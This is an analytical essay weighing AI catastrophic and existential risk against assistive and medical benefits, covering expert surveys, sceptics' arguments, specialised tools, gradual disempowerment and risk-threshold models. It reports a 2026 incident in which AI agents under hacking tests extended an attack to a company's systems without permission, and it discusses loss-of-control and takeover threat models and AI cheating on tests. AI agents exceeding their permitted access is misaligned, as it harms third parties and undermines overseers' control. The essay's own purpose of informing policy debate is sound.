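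The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the Hugging Face case for the United Nations in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. These closely match the conditions in the report he chaired in February. The panel also concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

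The case is better evidence than a laboratory scenario about a fictional company, because the victim was real and the agents' cooperation was not part of the test. But the agents were already being tested on hacking, so they did not have to come up with the idea of breaking into computers. They did, however, extend the attack to someone else's computers without permission. This shows that agents can ignore a limit when crossing it helps with the task, but it falls far short of showing that they want power.

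The incident was even further from causing extinction. The agents damaged a company's security, and OpenAI contained them. To threaten humanity, they would have had to survive attempts to shut them down, keep working together for a long time, gain power over the physical world, and defeat everyone who opposed them. Still, the response was slow. The attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A week's delay would matter much more if the agents could do more damage.

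The panel had already published a preliminary report in July, which found that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The finding is true, but it is little help in judging the size of the risk, because few complicated technologies come with scientific guarantees.

### Deliberate misuse

A catastrophe through misuse would require someone who wants to cause mass death, an AI that gives them help they could not easily get elsewhere, and a way past the practical obstacles. Their weapon would then have to spread faster than anyone could contain it. The AI would not need to be superintelligent or have a goal its developers did not intend.

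In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its lack of skill may have saved many lives, and the worry is that AI could give similar groups the skill they need.

AI models have much of the knowledge relevant to making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But making a weapon also requires people to obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult laboratory procedures. The best way to measure how much AI helps with this practical work is an uplift study, which compares people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Researchers can't legally or ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

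Uplift studies have had mixed results. Earlier ones found little or no effect, though they were small and their participants may not have resembled real attackers. A more recent study, which Anthropic carried out on its own model, found that AI without safeguards helped substantially. Bengio and colleagues say larger studies are needed to confirm this.

The companies' own safety documents are cautious, but easy to misread. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to a new model because of biological or chemical risks. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger and was taking precautions, and Anthropic said it could not rule the danger out. The two companies' tests could no longer rule out that a beginner could make a weapon with their models, but neither company had shown that this was possible.

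Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't fully check these judgements, because Anthropic is assessing its own product and withholds some details that could help attackers.

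Safeguards on the best-known chatbots would not prevent every misuse of AI. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards, and anyone can download many of these tools. In one experiment, researchers used one such tool to design a working virus with a heavily altered genome, although that virus infects only bacteria.

The hardest step to support is the one from a pandemic to extinction. A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive, protected by vaccines, quarantine and remote locations. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to overcome all of these protections, and several pathogens might be needed. Misuse is therefore a stronger argument for catastrophic risk than for existential risk. Misuse also depends less on future advances than loss of control does, because a dangerous person can supply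 the goals and much of the planning.

### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at about 16%, because a minority gave very high answers.

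Another group was asked about the same outcome, but only if it came about because people could not control advanced AI. This group's median was higher, at 10%. The two medians can't both be good estimates, because the second question covers only one way that outcome could happen. No individual contradicted themselves, since each question went to different people, but the result suggests that changing a few words in the question can double the estimate.

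Forecasting specialists gave much lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament held between June and October 2022 with 80 experts, only some of whom specialised in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants were asked about events by 2100, with a catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

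| Survey and group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% |
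| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% |

The experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments, and still ended up far apart.

None of these numbers is strong evidence. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. AI researchers know how the systems work, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how societies will use AI. People who think AI is very dangerous may also be more likely to study it or to answer a survey about it, and about one in seven of the people Grace and colleagues invited responded. All the answers predate the agent incidents of 2026.

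A deeper problem is that disagreements compound when an argument has several steps. If each of the five premises for loss of control is 50% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is about 3%. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 20% each it is 0.03%. Reasonable people could easily differ that much about each premise, so even careful reasoning can produce estimates a thousand times apart.

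### The sceptics' case

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely. They say one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI is not doing any of these to us. AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Before it could do without us, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories and power stations. Robotics is advancing slowly, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

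AI's dependence on people is a good argument against sudden extinction in the next few years. The argument is weaker over a century, because a system that plans ahead could wait until it no longer needed us. Even an AI that still needed people could keep humanity permanently under its control, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. But a superintelligence is by definition better than people at all of these things, so it is not surprising that it gets past every obstacle Swoboda and colleagues consider. Their reply shows that it would be a mistake to rely on stopping such a system after building it, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one.

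They are more convincing about the chances to intervene earlier. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to build it. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and companies under competitive pressure have reasons to play down the danger. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the threat and turn the computers off. In the Hugging Face case people did notice, but OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own.

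Other sceptics think the danger comes from human failings such as carelessness and malice, and conclude that we should deal with those rather than study superintelligence. The UN panel's finding about neglected cybersecurity supports their view of where the danger comes from. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may need to study the extreme scenarios to work out which failings matter most.

A simpler objection is that nobody has shown how present systems could cause extinction. Business Today reported on a discussion in MIT Technology Review in September 2026 in which one contributor saw no realistic path from today's AI to killing everyone. Another was more cautious because some risks once dismissed as speculative had become more plausible. The first contributor is right about today's AI, which should make people much less worried about this year than about 2050, because a danger decades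 away would also have no demonstrated path now.

Richards and colleagues also object to planning around distant forecasts. They argue that the unknowns multiply and that an outcome as bad as extinction can seem to justify anything, however improbable it is. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Swoboda and colleagues do not examine this objection. Part of it is correct, because nobody can test a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the result. But people can test several of the premises, and the experiments and incidents have begun to provide evidence about them. The sceptics' "extremely unlikely" is also a forecast about the distant future, and is no easier to test. The comparison with Pascal works if the probability is one in a billion, but at one in a hundred AI would be more like an ordinary risk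 that people insure against.

Finally, sceptics suspect the motives of companies that warn about their own products, since a machine powerful enough to end the world sounds worth investing in. Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of what they sell, and that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. Sceptics may also have commercial motives, since Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote their article, is a vice president at Google.

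Interests affect how far to trust the evidence, though they don't settle whether the warnings are true. Companies run many of the tests and decide what to publish. The independent assessments also share contributors, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between unconnected groups. Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel. Uuk co-wrote both the review of experiments and the philosophical review, and Carina Prunkl worked on the philosophical review and was a lead writer of the February report.

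### A range for comparing risks with benefits

In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical" until the past year. That is a fair description of deception, cheating on tests and agents that exceed their permissions, but an AI that people cannot stop and a pathogen that could kill everyone are still theoretical. The case for some catastrophic risk is therefore fairly strong, while the case for extinction still depends on conjecture at its most important steps.

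A reasonable range for existential catastrophe from AI this century is 0.4% to 10%. The low end is roughly the superforecasters' estimate. A much lower estimate would require near certainty that at least one of the premises is false, and evidence since 2022 has made the premises about unintended goals and access more credible. The high end is the researchers' median for loss of control. Some experts give much higher estimates, but those require confidence that people would fail to stop a hostile system, and nobody has direct evidence of that. The tournament's AI experts gave 3%, which falls between the two ends but is no more accurate than either.

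The tournament suggests a 2% to 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, including extinction. Both ranges reflect informed opinions, not statistical margins of error, so the true figure could lie outside them. They also cover all AI built this century. The risk from releasing one particular model, such as one used for captioning, must be smaller, and so must the amount of risk that a delay would remove. None of these surveys measured either.

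## Do the benefits and the dangers come from the same systems?

Most tools that help disabled people today would work without the kind of AI that might escape human control. Image description is a partial exception, because it usually relies on general-purpose models, some of which can also run as agents. Medicine is another, because the most ambitious medical advances people hope for may require AI far more capable than anything that exists now. People who say that the benefits and dangers come from "the same technology" may also be thinking of the methods, funding or habits of reliance that the two have in common.

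### Four meanings of "the same technology"

The benefits and dangers are most closely connected when both can come from the same trained model. An app that describes photographs for blind people may rely on a general-purpose model that can also write code and work as an agent, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did. Withdrawing that model would take away the descriptions too, but the company could instead keep the app and restrict the model's use as an agent.

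A much wider range of systems share methods and hardware. Casey Harrell's speech decoder, a captioning app and a frontier model are all neural networks, which learn through repeated small adjustments to a large set of numbers. Hawking's word predictor and a modern chatbot both predict the next word, but Hawking's predictor was less dangerous because it had no ability to hack into other systems. Shared methods matter more over the long run, because researchers can apply an improvement from a harmless system to a dangerous one.

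Money can connect AI systems that have little else in common. If a dyslexic student pays for a chatbot, the company can spend the fee on training its next frontier model. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reports that companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI each year, so one group's subscriptions probably make little difference. The hope of future cures may raise more money than disabled customers do. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of his father, who died of a disease shortly before a cure arrived. Amodei may be entirely sincere, and the story may still attract investors. But specialised AI can also raise money on its own. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s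 in the spotlight* reports that Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people.

Finally, the help and the danger can both come from handing tasks to machines. Someone with a brain injury might let an AI assistant manage their appointments, then their bank account, then their choice of medical treatment. Each step makes life easier but leaves them with less practice at deciding for themselves. If a whole society handed over its decisions this way, people might be unable to regain control of them, even if every system did exactly what its users asked.

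### What five uses need

How much a benefit depends on frontier models varies with the task:

| Use | Kind of model today | Least capability it needs | If frontier training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Specialised language model, or a general-purpose one | Ranking likely next words, ideally from the person's own writing | Would survive, since 2014 software was good enough to help |
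| Speech decoding | Specialised network trained on one person's brain signals, plus language models | Recognising attempted speech sounds and finding a sentence that fits them | Would survive and could keep improving |
| Captioning | Mostly specialised speech recognisers | Turning speech into text, including unusual voices and accents | Would survive and could keep improving |
| Image description | General-purpose model that accepts images | Recognising objects, reading print and answering questions about both | Would survive at today's quality, but might improve more slowly |
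| Discovery of new medicines | Mostly specialised models that design or rank molecules | Useful predictions about molecules, and perhaps far more for the largest gains | Current tools would survive, but some hoped-for cures might come later |

The last column assumes that companies stop training more capable frontier models but keep running the ones they have. Nobody has tried this, so the answers are inferences from how the tools work. A halt could also do indirect damage by bankrupting a company. Every image describer that ran on the company's servers would then stop, while one on a blind person's own phone would keep working. This gives blind people a second reason, besides privacy, to want tools that run on their phones.

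Speech decoding probably depends least on new frontier models. Its main practical limits are surgery, wires, daily setup and the small number of patients, and a better chatbot would not remove any of these. Prateek Madhav, who runs an Indian assistive-technology foundation, writes in the Hindustan Times that developers now build GPT-4-class models into brain–computer interfaces to anticipate what the user intends. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so even this would not require training a more capable model.

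Image description is a harder case because blind people ask open-ended questions. A specialised model can name the objects in a picture, but someone who wants to know which bill is overdue needs a model that can interpret bills and dates. Aguirre makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which need a lot of knowledge about the world to drive reliably, even though driving seems a narrow task. The person who got instructions from an app to chew an ointment might have had a better answer from a model with more medical knowledge.

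Still, none of this requires superintelligence, or an AI that makes long plans by itself. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Aguirre says they already do this because large models are expensive to run. Blind people might eventually get good descriptions from a model that can do little else, although its developers would probably need a large general-purpose model to train it.

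### The case for specialised tools

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks the greatest danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many subjects) and intelligence (doing the work well). He wants to prohibit systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three, and to keep what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of them or has it only to a limited degree. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable but narrow, and it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. An image describer is general but passive, because it only responds to questions. Aguirre would allow both, though he doesn't think every such tool is safe.

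To enforce the limit, he proposes capping the computation behind any AI output at 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, more than anyone had used to train a model by March 2025. He admits that such a cap would weaken over time, and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of frontier models, five years of progress would cut the computation a system needs almost a hundredfold, from 10<sup>27</sup> operations to about 10<sup>25</sup>. Assistive tools could then keep improving under the cap, but more dangerous systems would eventually fit under it too.

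The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a shorter proposal, has had far more publicity. Launched by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Of the three scientists who wrote with Hawking in May 2014, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek signed the statement, and Max Tegmark is president of the institute that launched it.

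The case for specialised tools comes from the organisers and signatories of the *Statement*, which doesn't mention medicine or disability. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) says they want controllable tools for specific problems in areas such as health and education. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, for example, wanted powerful tools to cure diseases and called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

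This is a strong argument about assistive technology. No use in the table needs superintelligence to keep helping people as it does now, so someone can consistently want superintelligence banned and want everyone with ALS to have a speech implant. The *Statement* would also not restrict today's frontier models and agents, which limits how much it could reduce the risk. It would do nothing about a terrorist who uses an existing model, or about agents that are dangerous without being superintelligent.

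Staying on the safe side of the line may also be difficult. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that people might easily make a very capable general system autonomous. A passive model can become an agent if someone writes a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out its answers. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what action to take. Either might help, but only if developers accept a less useful product and nobody else removes the restriction.

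Aguirre also concedes that his plan would delay cures, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that if humanity waits until it can build powerful AI safely, "almost everyone" will still get the benefits. That may be right if the wait is short, but if it lasts decades, most people who have ALS today will die before it ends.

### Do the largest health gains need very powerful AI?

The best-known case for this view is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone for days or weeks. Developers could run millions of copies at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would have all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart.

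Amodei wants AI to be a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people or laboratory robots to carry them out, and invents new methods, not just a better tool for analysing data. In his view, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and most of the rest follows from these discoveries. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that scientists adapted from the immune systems of bacteria. They had known about the natural mechanism since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He infers that hundreds of similar discoveries remain to be made by someone clever enough to see the connection, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as quickly.

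He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of progress in the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. His guesses about the results include:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and cures for most mental illnesses
- prevention of most genetic diseases, and perhaps cures for people who already have them
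- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei says his list has no rigorous method behind it, and some of the trends he cites fall short of his forecasts. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, still short of the 95% he forecasts. He supports his lifespan forecast by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, but he acknowledges that much of that gain came from saving children. Helping 80-year-olds reach 150 is a different problem because it requires slowing ageing.

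Disabled people may not welcome everything on the list. Amodei expects much of the progress against genetic disease to come from screening embryos, which would not help people who already have such a disease. Jutta Treviranus's worry about a society uncomfortable with human difference applies more directly to embryo screening than to unreliable software. Amodei expects screening for complex traits to be controversial but thinks most people would support screening for severe conditions.

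None of these forecasts has come due, because their timelines begin only when powerful AI exists. In 2024, Amodei thought it could exist as early as 2026. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* still says it could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. The evidence since 2024 therefore concerns weaker systems.

That evidence is encouraging about the early stages of drug development. CNA reports that several large drug companies have cut as much as half of the time it takes to create new molecules and start testing them in people. Novo Nordisk says that it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. If the rounds follow one another, that is about 12 weeks instead of 64. These are the companies' own figures, but they are believable, because software can rule out many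 molecules before anyone makes them. Global Times reports in *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* that AI took a few days to narrow more than 100 candidates for a COVID-19 drug to nine. The Chinese regulator has since conditionally approved the drug.

AI sped up the early development of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, but testing it in patients still takes years. AI identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that it took 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug, compared with three or four years by older methods. That saves 18 to 30 months from a process that usually takes 10 to 15 years, or roughly a tenth to a quarter of the total. A trial with 71 patients then had promising results. Insilico has now begun a trial with 320 patients,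 which will probably run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*.

It is less clear whether AI makes drugs more likely to work. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that AI-focused companies have a 45% success rate in phase II, the stage at which researchers usually first test whether a drug works in patients, against 29% for the whole industry. But City News Service cites a 2024 analysis that put the AI companies' rate at 40% and found it no better than usual. The two figures for AI are close, so the sources disagree mainly about the industry's usual rate. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a vendor's review updated in October, found that the US regulator had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. "It would be great for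 them to cure one," Aliza Apple, who runs an AI programme at the drug company Eli Lilly, told CNA in response to talk of curing all disease.

Both sides can use this record. Supporters of specialised tools can say that scientists are already finding drugs faster without a system that runs the laboratory by itself. Amodei can say that he would expect only modest gains from tools that help with just parts of the work. Neither kind of AI can do much about the years spent on trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approve very effective ones quickly, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. But those vaccines had the advantage of an emergency and a disease that people caught and recovered from within weeks. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to last long enough for people to develop the disease, however intelligent the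 drug's inventor.

Amodei's description of the benefit also weakens the claim that it needs powerful AI. He predicts that AI will compress the progress that human biologists would otherwise make over the next 50 to 100 years. By his account, people would eventually make most of these discoveries anyway, and better tools should help them do it sooner. Powerful AI would speed them up further, which matters little for humanity's long-term survival but could matter enormously to someone who is ill now. Harrell hopes for either a cure or speech implants for everyone like him. Specialised AI can probably deliver the implants. A cure may come too late for him without more powerful AI, and perhaps even with it.

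### Specialised models can be dangerous too

Keeping AI specialised removes only some of the dangers. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. A protein design model works in the opposite direction. A researcher chooses a shape, or a target the protein should attach to, and the model generates chains that are likely to fit. Other biological models learn patterns from the genomes of many organisms and generate new genetic sequences.

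The same steps can produce a medicine or a weapon. A protein that stops a virus from entering cells could be a treatment, while one that stops nerves from signalling could be a poison. Drug companies also use AI to identify safety risks so their chemists can discard harmful molecules. If a program ranks molecules by toxicity, someone who wants a poison can use the same ranking to choose the most toxic ones.

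Researchers used a specialised tool to design a virus that infects only bacteria. This suggests that the danger may extend beyond single molecules, though it is still a long way from a pandemic. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models in chemistry, said at an industry meeting that there are good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. That makes it hard to predict whether a medicine will work, and should also make it hard to predict how a new pathogen would behave in people. However, an attacker, unlike a drug developer, would not have to prove that anything was safe.

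Specialisation protects people from loss of control much better than from misuse. A protein model cannot make long-term plans or act on them, so it is very unlikely to resist being switched off. But it could help a malicious person cause harm, and a general-purpose chatbot might teach them how to use it. Limits on computation would not solve this problem, because biological models can be so small that a cap low enough to catch them would also prohibit every modern chatbot. Laws that apply only to frontier models would miss them too. Aguirre accepts that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

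### How people could lose control without a takeover

In the usual argument about loss of control, an AI pursues a goal that nobody intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever rebelled.

Some researchers argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. People can usually buy coffee because someone needs their labour and pays them for it. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, wages would largely disappear, and the economy would have less reason to produce what people want.

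Competition would make this hard to resist. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* gives the example of a hammer factory owner who has known her workers' families for years. When a rival's robots start making cheaper hammers, she has to replace her workers or go out of business. Governments might also be tempted to ignore their citizens, since a state that taxes AI companies instead of workers, and has automated its army and police, has less to fear from doing so. Kulveit told CBS News that such states might come to resemble today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian. Companies that gained from automation could also spend their profits influencing voters and politicians, which would make the change harder to reverse.

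Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may get richer, but AI makes most of the important economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford what they need to live. The researchers think this could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

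The early steps are easier to believe than the last ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will advance without interruption. A long plateau would give governments time to respond, for instance by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil.

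Disabled people's experience is relevant here because many already have little power in the labour market. Wealthy democracies have not taken away the votes of people who can't work, and many support them with taxes on other people's wages. But a vote does not guarantee a good life. Madhav writes that 76% of disabled people in India are unemployed and that only a little over half can read and write. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that every existing democracy still depends on the work of most of its citizens. No country has tried doing without that work, so we can't know from history whether people's rights would survive if one did.

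### Accepting help without giving up control

People can also become dependent on AI in their private lives. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who let AI agents do a task for them lose the skill and may be helpless when something goes wrong. If that were always true, assistive technology would be a small example of the larger danger, because it is meant to do things that people can't easily do alone.

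Elaine Short, a disabled researcher in AI and robotics at Tufts University, offers a better account of dependence in an article that UPI republished. She points out that nobody is fully independent, because everyone relies on other people for food, care and advice. Disabled people's needs are less typical and so more visible. They have had to think about what makes help welcome, and some have put spikes on their wheelchair handles to stop strangers pushing them without asking. Short concludes that good assistance is a partnership in which the disabled person stays in charge.

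Her laboratory has tried to build robots that work this way. A robot arm can move in almost as many ways as a human arm, but a joystick moves only forwards, backwards and sideways, so most people find it hard to steer the arm with one. AI can help by predicting what the person is trying to do and adjusting the movement. Short's team found that people quickly noticed this help, worked out what it was doing and learned to use it for their own purposes, whereas earlier research had assumed they would ignore it. People could take a robot trained to carry a cup of water and use it to water their plants.

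So a person can rely on a machine and still control it, provided they set the goal, can tell what the machine is doing, and can correct or stop it. Harrell depends heavily on his implant, but he decides what to say and fixes some of its mistakes. A patient whose insurer uses an algorithm to refuse treatment may have far less control, even without ever using an AI system themselves. Mitchell's worry about lost skills also applies less to many disabled people. A blind person who uses image descriptions does not lose the ability to see, although they might get out of practice at reading Braille.

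But Short's argument is about individuals, and gradual disempowerment could happen even to people who have perfect control of their own assistants. The factory owner might direct every movement of her robots, but her former workers would still have lost their wages and bargaining power. Partnership with machines can help people without taking away their autonomy, but it doesn't give an employer a reason to hire a person when a machine is cheaper.

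Mitchell suggests "strategic friction", which means deliberately interrupting the AI at certain points so that people have to take part. This could preserve some human skill and oversight at work, but it would burden some disabled people much more than other people. If Hawking's computer had asked him to approve every word twice, he would have had less control over his life. For someone like him, an extra check makes sense before a large payment or a change in medical treatment, but not before each sentence.

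## How much catastrophic risk would the benefits justify?

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on what people would gain from it and what they could have without it. A risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile under a given calculation. Thresholds for very powerful AI range from almost zero to 97%. A reasonable range for the probability of existential catastrophe from AI this century is 0.4% to 10%, so the choice of calculation often determines whether going ahead seems worthwhile.

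Two of the most detailed calculations, one by an economist and one by a philosopher, concern AI that would transform the economy or medicine, not captions or speech implants. But the philosopher's method also works for tools that improve disabled people's lives without extending them.

### More wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who must decide whether to switch on an AI that would make consumption grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. Switching it on carries a one-time risk that it immediately kills everyone. The planner wants to maximize total wellbeing over time, giving later years less weight and counting death as zero.

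How much risk is worth taking depends on how much good the extra money does. A thousand dollars helps a poor person far more than it helps a millionaire. Economists express this with a number for risk aversion. The higher the number, the faster the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and the less sense it makes to risk a good life for a richer one.

When risk aversion is 2, a year's wellbeing in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The average American now has 6 units. Doubling their consumption would give them 6.5 and multiplying it by ten would give them 6.9, but no amount of consumption could give them more than 7. Jones (2025) illustrates this in a set of slides by saying that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television. He chose the 7 to match American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly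 six times what an average person consumes in a year.

The planner would therefore be risking 6 units a year to gain at most one more. The actual gain is smaller, because people would get richer without the AI too. Over the whole future, wellbeing in the model adds up to 325 units without the AI and about 342 with it. The AI is worth using only if 342 times the chance of survival is more than 325, so the risk has to be below 4.9%. Even if the AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the total would be only 350, and the risk would have to be below 7.1%.

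| Risk aversion | Threshold for 10% growth | For infinite wealth at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds almost as much wellbeing as the one before, and the ceiling on wellbeing is so high that it hardly matters. In a simpler version of the model, the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. A planner with a risk aversion of exactly 1 would run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 55 times today's consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the same planner would never switch it on. Jones says he made up both yearly risks. Since such a small change in the risk reverses the decision, there is good reason to distrust any precise threshold.

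Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) is the published version of the paper. His 2025 slides give a threshold of "2% or less" when risk aversion is 2 or 3, so 4.9% may be a little high. With either figure, greater wealth alone would justify only risks in the lower half of the range from 0.4% to 10%. This result depends mainly on the assumption that extra money soon stops making people much better off, which is more plausible for rich countries than for poor ones.

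### Longer lives

The thresholds are much higher if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When risk aversion is 2, total wellbeing rises to about 458 units and the threshold to 29.0%. When risk aversion is 3, the threshold is 26.5%.

His explanation is that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Extra money quickly loses its value, but a lower risk of dying from one cause directly offsets a higher risk of dying from another. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of dying of disease this year. If AI cuts that to 0.5% but adds a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, their chance of surviving the year stays the same.

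Longer life accounts for nearly all of the higher threshold. If AI halved the death rate without speeding up growth, the same equation would still give about 26% when risk aversion is 2. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI would halve the death rate. If the rate fell by only a tenth, the threshold would be just under 10%, even with rapid growth. Drug companies' figures so far show that they are designing molecules faster, but they don't show a measurable fall in deaths across the whole population.

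The model also assumes that the planner must use this AI now or never have one. If specialised tools could prevent some of the same deaths, only the remaining deaths would count in favour of the riskier system. And if researchers could make the AI safer first, waiting might be better. Jones accepts this and suggests that calculations like his apply once the risk cannot fall any further. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, he does not regard his results as predictions or recommendations.

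Even a risk below the threshold may be well worth reducing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. A planner could therefore decide that a 3% risk from AI was worth taking and still want to spend a great deal on lowering it first.

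### The comparison with surgery

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer life much further. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical breakthrough everyone else alive today will die within a few decades.

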